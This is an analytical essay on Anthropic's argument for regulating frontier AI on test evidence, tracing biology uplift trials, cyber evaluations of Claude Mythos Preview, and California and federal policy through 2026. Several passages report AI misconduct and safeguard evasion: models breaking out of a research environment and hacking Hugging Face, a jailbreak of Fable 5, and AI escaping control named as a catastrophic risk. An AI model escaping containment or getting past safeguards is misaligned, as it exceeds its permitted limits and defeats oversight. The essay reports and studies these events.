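# Anthropic's case for regulating AI on test evidence before a disaster

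## The argument and its first statements, 2023 to 2024

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company that makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. Since 2023 the company has argued that governments should regulate the most capable AI models based on test results, without waiting for one of them to contribute to a catastrophe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this case to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. The company's second major statement, an essay titled *The case for targeted regulation*, came in October 2024 with newer evidence and different legal proposals.

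The argument concerns only catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) defined catastrophic risk as the risk of "large-scale devastation," such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The standard example is a biological weapon built with a model's help. Others are a major cyberattack and an AI system that escapes human control.

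### Testing for danger

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, here chiefly whether it could help someone cause harm on that scale. A model that only repeats what any textbook contains adds little to the danger, because that information is already available. Evaluators therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the internet and ordinary tools alone. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* adopted the same measure as a design principle.

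The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer whose author helped develop the idea in 2023, describes an experiment that would settle whether an AI model helps untrained people produce and release a particular weapon. Capable people with no relevant training would attempt the task with basic equipment, search engines and textbooks. Some would also have the model, and the two groups' results would be compared. Nobody can run this experiment, because it would involve releasing a real weapon, so evaluators use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks that resemble the hard parts of the work but use a harmless organism, or have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel to learn where advice helps most. Most often they give the model biology or chemistry questions that are easier than the real task.

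A model that does badly on an easy set of test questions is unlikely to be a competent adviser on weapons, but a good score doesn't show that a model is competent. It might still fail when a novice's cultures die for no visible reason, and only slow, expensive experiments can show whether it would. Scores can also mislead. Testers may miss an ability that better prompting, further training or extra tools could bring out, and a model may score well because it saw similar problems in its training data.

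The primer proposes agreeing in advance on how to respond to a worrying result. If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Such a rule suits people who disagree about how soon the capability will arrive, because it requires safeguards only once a model has the capability and little beyond testing before then.

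Anthropic adopted rules of this kind for itself in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. In the announcement, Anthropic (2023) gave a chess program as an example of Level 1. Level 2 covers models that show early signs of dangerous knowledge, but whose knowledge is too unreliable to be useful or no better than what a search engine provides. A model reaches Level 3 when it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows a low level of autonomy. The company left the definition of Level 4 for later.

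The line between Levels 2 and 3 was a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which stronger safeguards are required. For a model past that threshold, Anthropic promised security good enough that terrorists or criminal hackers would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. It also promised to withhold the model from users until expert attackers had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at Level 2.

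Anthropic undertook to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods), and at least every three months. It aimed to design the tests to trigger a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that falls just short of triggering the warning at one test can have at most four times as much effective compute at the next, which is still below the dangerous level, so the second test should catch it in time. This works if ability grows fairly smoothly with compute. Anthropic acknowledged that the design of such evaluations was "still a nascent area of research" and that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do.

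### The Senate testimony of July 2023

Amodei had argued for compulsory tests two months before the policy appeared, when he testified to senators on July 25, 2023 alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, grouped the risks of AI by how soon they would arise. Bias, misinformation and threats to privacy were already present. Loss of control over autonomous systems was further off, and he thought it too abstract for direct legislation. He wanted the senators to focus on the risks two to three years ahead, when people might misuse models for large-scale destruction, above all in biology.

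Amodei's main evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. Some steps in using biology to cause harm require specialist knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and the study tested whether models could supply it. Amodei reported that they could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He said that a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems of two to three years later suggested a substantial risk that they would fill in all of them, unless developers put safeguards in place.

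Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), posted the next day, added a few details. Experts had spent more than 150 hours probing the model through a private interface without the public product's monitoring. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, infrequently in most of the areas they studied and more often in others. Larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work and make possible some tasks that otherwise weren't. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and expected real danger in two to three years "rather than five or more". It also found that automatic filters and changes in training reduced harmful answers.

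That is nearly all the public learned. Amodei told the senators he was describing the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered them private briefings. There is good reason to be discreet about a study of how to make weapons, but outsiders had no tasks, scores or error rates to check. Anthropic also had not yet measured the model's advantage over a search engine, which is the comparison that defines uplift. Its post lists that measurement among the experiments still to run.

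Amodei's argument that AI could go from small effects to a grave threat in three years relied on the pace of the technology. He proposed that the power of an AI system is roughly the number of chips that train it, multiplied by the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. He gave a growth rate for each, and multiplying the yearly growth factors gives the yearly growth in power. Chip speed, for example, doubles every one to two years, which at the slower rate is a factor of √2, or about 1.41, per year.

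| | Slow end | Fast end |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, per year | × 2 | × 5 |
| Speed of chips, per year | × 1.41 | × 2 |
| Efficiency of algorithms, per year | × 2 | × 2 |
| All three together, per year | × 5.7 | × 20 |
| Over two years | × 32 | × 400 |
| Over three years | × 180 | × 8,000 |

Even the slow end of the three-year range is very fast, and the two ends differ by a factor of more than 40. But these figures are multiples of the input to a model, and the testimony offers no way to convert them into danger. Nobody knew whether models could supply the missing steps in weapons work with 30 times the input, or with 3,000 times, or whether some steps depended on laboratory practice that no amount of text could replace.

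*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, held by the British government at Bletchley Park that November, put the growth of available computation at eightfold a year, which is consistent with his Senate figures for chips and their speed. Amodei said general improvement was predictable, but he conceded the central difficulty, that it was "very difficult to predict" when a model would acquire any specific skill, including dangerous ones. This unpredictability weakens the forecast of two to three years and strengthens the case for frequent tests. It is also a problem for the sixfold margin in Anthropic's own policy, since an ability that appears suddenly could cross the whole margin between one test and the next.

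Amodei asked for protection of the chip supply and of the models themselves. He also asked for a "testing and auditing regime" like those for cars and aircraft, in which new models "should have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and before release. Seven companies had just promised the White House that they would test their models voluntarily, and Amodei suggested that legislation could make the tests compulsory and set the standard for passing. In *Charting a path to AI accountability*, published in June, Anthropic had already asked for mandatory outside testing before release. Amodei accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and said that this "may be a necessary outcome".

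His third request was for money for the science of measurement, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, in charge. He told the senators that without measurement, the regulatory apparatus would "all be a rubber stamp" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). He also supported a power of recall because he expected that tests would at some point clear a model that later turned out to be unsafe. Asked what Congress should do first, he again named the testing regime and gave a target of 2025 or 2026 for the biological risks, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

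### The essay of October 2024

Anthropic's *Policy recap Q4 2023* offered the RSP as a prototype for regulation, "though crucially, not as an alternative" to it. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) called for outside bodies to test frontier systems. By the time the October essay appeared, the company had a year's experience with the RSP and had just revised it. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), kept the basic promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

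In the essay, Anthropic gave governments eighteen months to act. "The window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast," it wrote, citing progress on two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, Claude 2 solved 1.96% in October 2023, the coding agent Devin solved 13.5% in March 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% in October 2024. On the hardest section of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best score rose from 38.8% in November 2023 to 59.4% in June 2024 and 77.3% in September 2024. Human experts scored 81.2%.

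These large gains, made in about a year, showed that models were improving quickly at programming and science. Both tests measure useful skills, but Anthropic argued that the same broad abilities also serve destructive ends. That argument is reasonable but limited, and the direct evidence of danger was weaker. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had found that several models answered science questions about as well as people with doctorates. Anthropic's own testers had found that models could already assist with many tasks in offensive hacking, though the essay gives no numbers. Anthropic conceded that the uplift from a frontier model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was "still relatively small", but said it was growing rapidly.

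As in 2023, the danger Anthropic had measured was slight, and its case for legislation rested on the trend. The testimony had put the danger two to three years away, between July 2025 and July 2026. The essay gave governments eighteen months to act, until April 2026, so a government that used all of that time could have acted after the danger had begun.

Anthropic asked for three things in a law:

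- **Transparency.** Companies would have to publish policies like the RSP and the risk evaluations of each new generation of models, with some mechanism to verify that the statements were true.
- **Incentives for better practice.** A company could meet a duty to publish by declaring very weak safeguards. Regulators might therefore name the threats that a policy must address, or set standards for it. Anthropic was "uncertain about the exact mechanism" but wanted a flexible one.
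- **Simplicity and focus.** Rules should be "as surgical as possible", because burdensome or illogical ones would discredit the whole effort to prevent catastrophes.

This list does not include the 2023 demand that a model pass mandatory tests before its release. Anthropic preferred a federal law, which would be uniform across the country and could draw on the government's knowledge of bioterrorism and cybersecurity. But it doubted that Congress would move fast enough, so it also wanted work on state laws to continue as a backstop. California had just failed to enact one, SB 1047.

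### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the case comes to this:

1. Tests can reveal a dangerous capability before anyone has used it to do harm.
2. Present trends will bring such capabilities within a few years.
3. Legislation takes about as long, so governments must start before the capabilities arrive.
4. Rules that legislators write after a disaster will be worse than rules they write beforehand.
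5. Duties tied to measured capability cost little until a model is capable enough to need them.

Anthropic's case rests on the claim about tests, and its *An AI policy tool for today* accordingly described the ability to evaluate AI systems as "a precursor to smart AI regulation". The claim is less secure than it looks, because cheap tests are most informative while models fail them. Once models pass, regulators need the experiments that take months and cost the most, just when time is shortest. Amodei himself expected tests to clear some models wrongly, so the claim holds only in a modest form, that tests give warning often enough to be worth acting on.

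Neither text gives much support for the claim about legislation. The essay raises concerns about the pace of Congress but doesn't say how long comparable laws have taken. If the claim is right, a slower legislature has to begin earlier, with weaker evidence.

The essay predicts that delay might bring "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that hampers progress and still fails to prevent the risks, but it cites no case where this happened. The senators at the 2023 hearing pointed to social media, where Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut said the mistake was "to delay and disregard the dangers". But their complaint was that Congress did next to nothing after the harm came, not that it passed a bad law in a panic. Amodei's comparison with early aviation also gives the prediction little support, because he wanted a system that could absorb new knowledge of "what makes planes crash", and much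 of that knowledge comes from crashes.

The claim that the burden would be small is more important than its place at the end suggests, because it lowers the standard of proof for the forecast. If the sceptics are right and dangerous capabilities are decades away, no model reaches the threshold, and companies have paid only for tests and paperwork. Anthropic granted that the burden would not be "literally zero" and called it small and manageable, though it also estimated that a serious probe of one field takes experts more than a hundred hours. The burden stays small only below the threshold. A company that crosses it without safeguards ready has to stop, perhaps for a long time, and a test that triggers too early would force it to stop needlessly. The premise also fits the essay better than the testimony, because a rule that every new model must pass a battery of tests before release burdens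 companies from the first day, whether or not the forecast comes true.

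## What later tests found and how governments responded

Amodei's forecast about biology was for the period between July 2025 and July 2026, and the eighteen months that Anthropic had given governments ended on 30 April 2026. Since the essay appeared, companies have run trials with human participants, outside researchers have tested novices in a real laboratory, and a British government institute has measured how well models attack computer networks.

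### Claude Opus 4 and the written plans

In May 2025, two months before the forecast window opened, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the Level 3 safeguards of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first time it had applied them to a model. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but according to its *Activating ASL3 protections*, the policy requires the stronger safeguards unless the company can show that a model is sufficiently far below a capability threshold. The threshold here was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

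The most direct evidence came from a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Dividing each score by the internet-only score gives the uplift, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had reached 1.53.

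Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but too close to the limit for Anthropic to rule out the danger. The other results were mixed. Deloitte's experts questioned the model for three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process. Some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. But on 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat human experts on only 17, one fewer than earlier Claude models and far short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Every participant in the uplift trial, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error.

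So Anthropic acted on a suspicion, but it also had a practical motive. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company expected the first version of the safeguards to have faults and wanted to find them before the safeguards became necessary. The main safeguard uses separate AI models to read what users send and what Claude answers, and to block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find a reliable way around these filters, and it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights.

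Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, objected that outsiders could not tell what the trial had measured, because Anthropic published neither the rubric nor the reasoning behind its thresholds. The internet-only score was 25%, so a fivefold uplift would mean a score of 125%. If 100% was the maximum, no model could have reached the threshold for significant risk. Ho and Berg also argued that companies have a reason to test too gently, because a worrying result obliges them to add safeguards. They added that the public had to take even the most detailed company reports on trust.

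They nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely justified, because the tests were too weak either to prove the danger or to rule it out. That reasoning is sound for a single cautious decision but awkward as a general rule. If a company must add safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a danger, a bad test triggers them as easily as a dangerous model does.

Anthropic replied to sceptics in September 2025 in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*. It accepted that written plans are imperfect stand-ins for real attempts, but argued from how results had changed over time. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference between people with a language model and people with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists another trial that supports this. In 2024, Anthropic tested Claude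 3 with 30 experts and also found no significant uplift. The trials had different designs, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but models do seem to have become useful for this kind of planning between 2024 and 2025.

### The laboratory trial

Anthropic had also run a small laboratory experiment in 2024. Eight people attempted basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and Claude made no visible difference. Everyone did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many had suggested. Anthropic then helped sponsor a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

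The Forum helped fund the largest trial so far. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted tasks that together model the production of a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

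Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the core sequence of tasks (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). AI made no detectable difference to this outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance, but it seemed to help with parts of the work. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a gap just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance, to 2.62.

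The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result makes a very large effect from the models of mid-2025 unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

Tests done on a computer gave quite different results. Zhang (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biology problems. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted using only the internet.

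Part of the gap comes from how researchers score the tests. A written plan earns marks for each correct part, so it can score 63% and still contain an error that would make the whole attempt fail in a laboratory. The work also requires manual skill and a trained eye. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, probably because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. Novices also can't easily tell when a model is wrong. The models often gave incorrect details for one of the harder tasks, and the people using them chose the right materials no more often than the internet group did.

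Another reason is that a model can write most of a plan by itself, while a person has to do all the work at a laboratory bench. In Zhang's study, models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices were already limiting the results on written tasks. Written trials therefore measure mostly what the model knows, while laboratory trials measure how much of that knowledge a beginner can use. The 2023 forecast was about missing knowledge, which written trials test fairly well, but a terrorist's success would also depend on the ability to use that knowledge.

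### The newest biology results

Newer models have done better, but the evidence about them has become harder to interpret. In April 2026 Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task, and checked it for 18 critical errors, any one of which would guarantee failure. Those who used Claude Mythos Preview, its newest model, made 4.3 such errors on average, significantly better than a control group of six people with only the internet. Nobody wrote a protocol without critical errors, and Anthropic had set the threshold for a notable result at fewer than 1.8. People using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, worse than the 5.6 of an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over an extra day, which may explain the difference, but with ten people in each group it may also be chance.

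In a second trial, all ten participants had access to the model while planning catastrophes worse than any recent natural pandemic. Anthropic described no internet-only group. Graders compared the results with plans people had made with help from earlier models and saw no clear advance. The company admitted that its conclusions "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results", because the model had reached the top of many of the tests that give a simple score.

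By June 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Mythos 5 as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the next threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the September 2026 model, agreed that the newer model probably fell short of that threshold too. The reviewers objected that the finding may have depended on fewer than ten experts, three of them for chemical weapons. They also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders access to the model to study other risks.

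Another company, Reflection, used a different baseline when it tested its model Beam in November 2026. It compared novices who used Beam with novices who used Kimi K3, a competitor's model that was already available. The trial was small and involved no laboratory work, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the result was not statistically significant. The choice of baseline matters more than the result. Comparison with the internet measures how much AI has raised the danger overall, while comparison with a rival model measures only what one more release adds, which can stay near zero as the total keeps rising.

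### Claude Mythos Preview and computer security

The clearest evidence of danger came from computer security, which Amodei had not put first in 2023. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported. Within a few weeks Anthropic had used it to find thousands of flaws, unknown to the software's developers, across every major operating system and web browser. The model could also write exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a break-in. Anthropic offered it to organisations that maintain important software so that they could repair the flaws first.

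Outsiders could check little of this when Anthropic described the findings, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and publishing the details would have helped attackers. But the UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it reported that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran the model on a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

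A month later the institute tested a newer version of the same model. It finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten it finished a second simulation that no model had completed before. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

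These simulations were easier than real targets. The attacker started inside the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation. The institute was also running out of hard tasks, because Mythos Preview succeeded every time at the six longest exercises in the set used to measure the trend.

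Sceptics suspected that Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities had been exaggerated. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, across some fifteen benchmarks, but that its advantage in finding flaws was much less certain. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to search for them. Older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it outdid earlier tools.

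Nobody has published a test of this claim that compares the model with an older one on an equal budget. The older model would serve as a control, as the internet-only group does in studies of biology uplift. The independent results on exploits don't depend on that comparison. Epoch AI concluded that the abilities were real and that, if they became widely available, software makers would have to repair flaws much faster.

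### The forecasts on their due dates

Amodei's biology forecast was close on knowledge, but the full forecast remained unproven. By July 2026 Anthropic treated its best model as a significant help with known weapons, and novices with AI could outscore experts on several kinds of biology problem. But no published trial had shown that AI could get untrained people through the laboratory work, and even doctoral biologists using Mythos Preview wrote plans that would fail. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological risks "may soon follow" those in computer security, which suggests that they had not fully arrived.

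The safeguards came on time, in May 2025. There is no public record of a biological attack that depended on a model's help. This is weak evidence for or against the forecast, because the forecast assumed models without safeguards, while the leading models had them, and such attacks are rare anyway.

The essay's deadline was a judgment about how long governments could safely wait, so it can't be scored as strictly, but it closely fits events in computer security. Mythos Preview appeared 23 days before the eighteen months ended, with abilities that its maker considered too dangerous to release. The model could attack at least weakly defended networks, and the safeguard was the company's own decision to hold it back. A break-in in July caused harm, though far less than a catastrophe would.

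The Mythos case is the best support so far for the claim that tests can give warning before harm. A company and a government institute both measured the ability in April, and the break-in came three months later. The trend argument also held up well, though the danger that Amodei had stressed most did not come first. Congress had still passed no law on frontier safety when the deadline expired, and the only binding American rules of that kind were transparency laws in a few states. That supports the claim that legislation is slow, though the executive branch moved much faster.

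### Washington's steps in 2026

By 10 June 2026 President Trump had issued an executive order on AI, which Amodei welcomed as an incremental step towards a larger role for government. The order came about two months after the Mythos Preview results. Amodei thought those results had made the evidence "undeniable" and saw more policymakers willing to act.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Department of Commerce ordered the company to suspend foreign users' access to both. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not easily separate users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The company said the government was concerned about a possible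 "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" of Fable 5, meaning a trick that gets past the safeguards in limited circumstances. Anthropic replied that other models, including GPT-5.5, offered the same capability. Access returned on 1 July, according to the release dates in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026).

Later that month OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, then began monitoring its models' reasoning more closely and tightened limits on their internet access. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI,'* reported that OpenAI attributed the new controls to the break-in and to its finding that an unreleased model called Astra posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under OpenAI's safety framework. Astra had taken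 no part in the hack. That year Anthropic also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with the president, followed on 29 September. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. In December, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

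The executive order came after test results and before any known break-in of this kind. The June directive also responded to a finding about a model, but that finding concerned a gap in the model's safeguards, and the government published no test showing how serious it was. The accord came after the Hugging Face incident, but also after OpenAI's finding about Astra, the June dispute and Amodei's call for binding rules.

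The order of events cannot show which of these led the White House to act. It also faced other pressures. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over its blacklisting as a supply-chain risk, and Congress was negotiating over whether to override state AI laws, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted. Crediting the tests would require records of what officials read and argued over before each decision, or a comparable government that experienced the incident without having the tests. Britain is only a partial comparison. It had the test results first-hand, and its institute responded with security advice and plans for harder tests. The June directive, which briefly cut British users off from Fable 5, helped prompt a government review of the country's dependence on American models.

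## What the evidence should oblige companies to do

Anthropic's demands on lawmakers rose and fell while the evidence grew. In 2023 Amodei wanted models to pass compulsory tests before release. A year later, when models were more capable, the company lobbied against letting a state enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. By June 2026 it wanted governments to have the power to block releases, and by October it was showing Congress a draft bill that would have made such a power very hard to use. These changes bear on the argument's last two premises, that legislators write better rules before a disaster than after one, and that duties tied to measured capability burden companies little until a model is dangerous.

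### SB 1047 and the problem of timing

SB 1047 was a California bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety protocols with enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. A new state agency would have issued guidance. The state could also have sued a company for large penalties over an inadequate protocol even if nothing had gone wrong, which Anthropic called pre-harm enforcement.

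In a July letter to a committee chair in the state assembly, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill in that form. It argued that AI safety was still a matter of original research, so the state might "simply be wrong about what is actually effective". It cited its own experience with the RSP, which senior staff, including Amodei, had spent months refining, but which still proved ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product launch.

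Anthropic proposed that each company decide what goes in its protocol and publish it. Before any harm, the state could act only against a company that failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, which the bill defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, the quality of the protocol would be a factor in deciding whether the company took reasonable care. A company whose weak protocol contributed to the disaster would share liability, even if someone else carried out the attack.

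Anthropic expected the threat of liability to make companies prevent catastrophes while leaving them free to use their own expertise. Sceptics could ignore risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril", but the public would be in danger too. The threat of damages is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can lose no more than it owns and an attack that killed thousands could cost far more. Damages also come after the catastrophe, and Anthropic's case was that governments should act before one.

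California's legislators adopted many of the amendments. They dropped the new agency and greatly narrowed enforcement before harm occurs. In August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Anthropic still worried that the state's attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that another state office could set binding requirements for auditors. The bill did not become law.

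Amodei, who signed the August letter, thought experts disagreed largely because AI was progressing so quickly. He thought serious misuse might be possible in one to three years, so some rules were urgent. But methods of reducing the risk were changing just as quickly, and an early law might require the wrong ones. He wanted a law that could adapt, for example by using outside auditors or by requiring a safety process without prescribing its contents. Prescriptive rules like those for aircraft and cars might make sense later, perhaps in two to three years.

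This is hard to reconcile with his Senate testimony. In 2023, when people knew even less about how to test models, he asked for a rule that models must pass tests before release, which is pre-harm enforcement. He also stressed the need for better measurement, so he may have meant the tests to become binding only once they worked, but neither letter contains that explanation.

Amodei gave his own explanation in June 2026. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see serious risks coming but not what form they would take, so a law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the main dangers. He had seen this happen several times with the RSP. He warned that when a company gives itself a fixed list of requirements, those that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Laws are also much harder to revise than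 a company's own policy. This reasoning explains the letters better than it explains the testimony.

If legislators are likely to write bad rules both in ignorance and after a disaster, they need to act after tests have revealed a danger and before it does harm. Two details suggest that Amodei was right that early rules are likely to be bad. SB 1047 initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations), and by 2026 Anthropic wanted a threshold a tenth as high. The July letter also listed misuse and destructive autonomy as the catastrophic risks, but not AI systems that automate research, which Anthropic later treated as a separate risk. But the time between warning and harm was only three months in the Mythos case, and Congress rarely passes a contested law that quickly.

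### SB 53 and the transparency laws

California's next attempt, SB 53, was a transparency bill. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it in September, and the state then enacted it as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the act will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

The bill applied to large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These developers would have to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a powerful new model, they would also have to publish a summary of its risks and the steps they had taken under the framework. They would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, the period Anthropic had requested in place of SB 1047's 72 hours. They would also have to give the state confidential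 summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The bill would legally protect employees who reported violations or serious dangers.

A company would face monetary penalties for breaking the commitments in its framework, but it would write those commitments itself and, as Anthropic had warned in 2024, could promise very little.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for supporting the bill. The bill would require companies to keep doing what Anthropic and other leading developers already did, and it would prevent them from cutting back on safety and disclosure to compete. AI progress would also continue while Washington tried to agree on a federal law. Anthropic also wanted improvements. It thought that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, that companies should have to give more detail about their tests, and that regulators should be able to update the rules.

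SB 53 supports the claim that early duties can place little burden on companies, but mainly because the leading companies were already doing most of what it required. That also limits the law's effect. It gives outsiders better information and makes companies' promises enforceable, but it does not give the state power to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic also supported two other transparency laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and argued for a similar federal standard.

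### The June 2026 framework

Amodei had seen transparency as a way to gather evidence, so that legislators could later write precise rules for the risks that proved real. In June 2026 he wrote that "now the risks are clearly here". His main example was Mythos Preview. He thought the first government responses were at least a year behind the technology. He again compared AI with aviation, arguing that frontier models should undergo testing and auditing and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that falls short.

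This was close to his position in 2023. It also came nearly two years after the August letter, roughly when he had thought prescriptive rules might become sensible, but he had expected best practices to be better established by then. The dangers were already arriving, yet Anthropic (2026) admitted in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a legislative proposal published with the essay, that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist".

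The framework would apply to companies that develop models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework, a report with each major release, and an overall risk report at least every six months. The risk report would also cover models in internal use that were substantially riskier than the public ones.

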